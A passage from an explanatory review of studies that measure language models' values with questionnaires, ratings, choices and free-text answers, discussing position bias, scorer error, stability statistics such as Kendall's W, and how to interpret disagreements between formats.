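| Choices and free answers | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Ratings and free answers | 18 | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |

The figure for ratings and choices is higher partly because both tasks used the same labels. A scoring program had labelled each prewritten reply with the values it supports or opposes. If the program wrongly labelled a reply as favouring security, a model that rated the reply highly and also chose it would appear to value security in both tasks. For the free answers, the program had to label new text and could make different mistakes.

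For single situations, the link between ratings and free answers was very weak. The researchers scored the similarity between the value profiles from ratings and free answers on a scale from −1 to 1. Matching a free answer with ratings from the same situation instead of a random one raised the score by a median of only 0.07.

The order of the options had a statistically significant effect in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it, but the size of the effect varied a lot. Qwen2.5 14B's choices were 1.6 percentage points from an even split between the first and second option. Ministral 8B chose the first option 66% of the time, and Llama 3 8B chose it 39%.

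The most consistent result came from a fourth task, in which the models chose between their own free answer and the prewritten replies. All 17 qualifying configurations preferred their own answer, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always the prewritten reply) to +1 (always its own). The models' choices were therefore consistent with what they wrote, but this is weak evidence about their values. A free answer can include a compromise that the prewritten replies leave out, so a model might prefer it because it is better advice.

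### The PVQ and the free answers

Chetvergov and colleagues also gave the models the 40-item PVQ. Across 14 configurations, the median rank correlation between the PVQ and the free answers was 0.04. Didenko and colleagues cite this figure as a sign that the two hardly agree and a reason to use a single format in their own test.

The figure is correct, but the PVQ and the free answers differ in content as well as format, because the PVQ's portraits are unrelated to the 5,144 situations. The average rankings help show how much this difference matters.

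| Value | PVQ | Ratings of replies | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The PVQ ranking correlates at 0.15 with the free answers and only 0.10 with the ratings of replies, even though those ratings use the same kind of six-point likeness scale as the PVQ. The format therefore can't be the main reason for the mismatch with the ratings, and it may not be the main reason for the mismatch with the free answers either. The comparison is rough because the number of configurations behind each column varies from 14 to 34.

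Universalism's rank shows how the choice of situations can affect the results. It came ninth mainly because the scoring program detected it in only 4.5% of the free answers, though those answers nearly always supported it. A dilemma about a roommate gives a model little reason to mention the welfare of all people and nature. On the PVQ, every value has its own portraits and so has the same chance to score well.

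Benevolence ranks in the top four in every column and power in the bottom three, so a bias against certain numbers or positions probably doesn't explain either result. Socially desirable responding could still explain both. Conformity ranges from first to ninth, so one test isn't enough to describe how much these models value it.

### Endorsing a value and acting on it

Huang and colleagues found that ten models had very similar PVQ profiles. They also tested the models on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote an action for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers turned these actions into 15,000 questions with four options each and counted how often each model chose the action for each value.

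The correlation between PVQ scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 Americans who took both tests. The researchers describe this as a gap between knowing and acting that models share with people. A uniform response style can't explain this result or the similarity between the PVQ profiles.

The difference between 0.32 and 0.41 is too small to mean much. With only ten values, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.8. People's choices were also noisy. When they saw the same question again with its options reordered, they gave the same answer 69% of the time.

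The models' choices, by contrast, were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. They also correlated at 0.99 with the average of the human choices, even though individual people differed widely. All ten models may have the same values, but differences in the quality of the options could produce the same pattern. In one example, a separated parent is upset that their son will meet his father's new partner. One option is to use their position as a parent to insist on being consulted, and another is to propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. Most advisers would suggest the meeting, whether or not they value power.

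If the actions written for some values are usually better advice, every sensible respondent will choose them, and researchers will learn little about anyone's priorities from the choices. They could check this by matching the actions on quality of advice, the way Okada and colleagues matched statements on desirability.

### Do models keep their order?

Didenko and colleagues studied the differences between models, not the ranking of values within each one. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable options. One option was more secular or more emancipative (favouring autonomy and equality over obedience). A model's score is the percentage of times it chose that option.

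The scenarios covered seven topics and four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf, and judging another person's behaviour. Eleven models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

To see whether the models kept their order, the researchers ranked them in each condition and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are the same and close to 0 if they disagree as much as possible. Without the correction for ties, the formula is:

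W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of conditions and n is the number of models. S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average rank total.

Suppose three models rank 1, 2 and 3 in one role and 1, 3 and 2 in another. Their totals are 2, 5 and 5, with an average of 4, so S = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and W = 72/96 = 0.75. That sounds high, but random rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is already 0.5 for two conditions. Converting W to an average rank correlation makes it easier to interpret:

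average rank correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

In the example, this is 0.5. The next table shows the results. The last column estimates the correlation that perfectly stable models would reach. This estimate is below 1 for roles and topics because each role and topic had its own scenarios.

| What changed | Axis | W | Average W by chance | Average rank correlation | Correlation if stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
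| Role | Emancipative | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Role | Secular | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Topic | Emancipative | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Topic | Secular | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Language | Emancipative | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Language | Secular | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Temperature | Emancipative | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Temperature | Secular | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

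The models kept their order better than chance in every row, but the order was stable mostly at the top and bottom of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role on both axes. In the middle, T-lite moved between 19th and 4th place on the emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b moved between 4th and 18th on the secular axis.

Scores changed more with the model's role and the topic than with the language or temperature. Averaged over all the models, they rose from 57% when the model acted as an agent to 80% when it judged someone else. Across topics, they ranged from 55% for science to 76% for family. Switching to Russian moved a model's score by only three or four points on average, and changing the temperature had no significant effect. Some of the difference between roles may come from the scenarios, since no scenario appeared in more than one role.

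A stable response style would also produce a stable order. The researchers could identify the position of the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and it came second in 129 of them (91.5%). They kept the order of the options fixed in the main test, so a model that favoured the second option would look more secular and emancipative in every role, topic and language. The second option was also slightly longer and more cautiously worded on average, which could lead some models to choose it.

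Suppose two models would both score 60% if they considered only the content. On a fifth of the scenarios, however, they ignore the content, and one always picks the second option while the other always picks the first. If the position is the same in the remaining scenarios, their scores would be:

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 91.5 = 66.3%

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 8.5 = 49.7%

That is a gap of 17 points between models with the same values, on a test where the actual scores range from 55% to 84%. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but the records don't include its size or the models involved. They plan to repeat part of the test in both orders.

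The test also doesn't show whether each model keeps its own ranking of values. For that, Didenko and colleagues cite *Stick to Your Role!*, a 2024 study in which Grgur Kovač and colleagues gave the 40-item PVQ to 21 models in different contexts. Without a persona, the stability of a model's own value profile ranged from 0.17 to 0.84 across models. When the models played personas, the order of the personas on a value had a stability of only 0.15 to 0.50 from one context to another. People's order on a value was more stable even over several years, at 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28.

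Kovač and colleagues also found correlations below 0.3 between the values the models expressed and their behaviour in a donation task. The relationship was similarly weak in the Reddit scenarios. The low correlations could mean that the PVQ answers mostly reflect response style, or that a single donation decision depends on much besides a general value.

### Reading values from free text

Free text avoids most of the response styles that affect questionnaires, but scoring it adds errors of its own.

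Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, automated the process:

1. The model answers questions designed to bring out its values.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits the answers into short statements, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights.
3. ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers trained for this purpose, judges whether each statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes it.
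4. The score for a statement is the probability of "support" minus the probability of "oppose". The researchers average it over all the relevant statements.

They compared this method with questionnaires on 17 models. Schwartz's theory arranges ten values in a circle and predicts positive correlations between neighbouring values and negative ones between distant values. In the questionnaires, almost all the correlations were positive, as one would expect if some models rate everything higher. Centring the scores didn't restore the predicted pattern, so a uniform bias can't be the only problem. The free-text scores came much closer to that pattern.

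Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama's training may have contributed to this apparent success for free text. ValueLlama learned how values relate to one another and uses those relations when it scores. If it tends to detect conformity wherever it detects tradition, the two will correlate whatever the models write, and the circle could come from the scorer.

On 200 items from psychological questionnaires, ValueLlama was right about relevance for 90.0% and about support or opposition for 91.5%. These items are shorter and clearer than most chatbot replies. Even errors at this rate can act like a response style. If the scorer confused support and opposition in 8.5% of statements, a score of 0.80 would shrink to 0.80 × (1 − 2 × 0.085) = 0.66. All scores would shrink in proportion, much as they do with midpoint responding, so the ranking would stay the same. Errors that affect some values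 more than others would also change the ranking.

Such differences can be large. Chetvergov and colleagues scored the same free answers with five methods, including ValueLlama. Universalism ranked among the bottom two values with ValueLlama but among the top three when another program scored the same extracted statements. It is hard to check the methods against human judgement, because the three people who labelled each of 200 answers had an agreement of only about 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

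Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, tried to avoid such labels altogether. In their test, models rate replies to real questions on a scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The test is sometimes grouped with free-text measures, although the models don't write anything. Chetvergov and colleagues took one of their four collections from this test.

The method for matching each reply to a value is new. In total, 681 people rated the replies, about 46 for each, and filled in the 21-item PVQ. A reply counted as a measure of security, for example, if people who cared more about security also rated it as more like their own thoughts. The correlation had to be at least 0.3 and statistically significant.

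When Han and colleagues applied this kind of check to samples from two existing data sets, ValueNet and FULCRA, only 5% and 10% of the items, respectively, matched their original labels. Some of the other labels may still be right. For example, a reply about helping a sick friend clearly expresses benevolence, but if nearly everyone agrees with it, agreement won't correlate with benevolence.

The new labels have errors too. The researchers tested 520 replies against ten values, and 549 of the 5,200 correlations passed. With 46 people per reply, about 4% of the correlations, or roughly 220, would pass by chance even if no reply was related to any value, so a considerable share of the labels could be accidental.

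The 44 models generally scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition. Han and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options and centred the scores, so position bias or a uniform shift in the scores is probably not the cause of this ranking. Smaller models gave similar scores on all ten values, which may mean their ratings depended less on the content of the replies.

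### What a disagreement can mean

When two formats give different results, there are several possible explanations, and each predicts something that a researcher can check.

| Explanation | What the researcher should find |
|---|---|
| Response style | The result changes when the same items have reversed options or a reversed scale. |
| Scorer error | The result changes when another scorer reads the same text. |
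| A value that depends on the situation | The same difference appears again in new situations of the same kind, whatever the format or scorer. |

These explanations can also combine. The PVQ and the free answers differed in situations, format and scoring, so we can't tell from the correlation of 0.04 which of these mattered. Asking the models free-text questions about the situations in the PVQ's portraits would be a better test of the format.

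The difference between roles in Didenko and colleagues' study is a good candidate for a value that depends on the situation. A model might approve when someone defies their family but hesitate to arrange it on a user's behalf, because the user would face the consequences. Many people would make the same distinction. Confirming this would require putting the same scenario to a model in all four roles, with the options in both orders.

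If the difference is real, a single score depends on the mix of situations in the test. With the averages above, these models would score 74% on a test with three judging scenarios for every agent scenario, and 63% on a test with the opposite proportions. Neither score would describe the models' values in general, even though they wouldn't be artifacts of response style.
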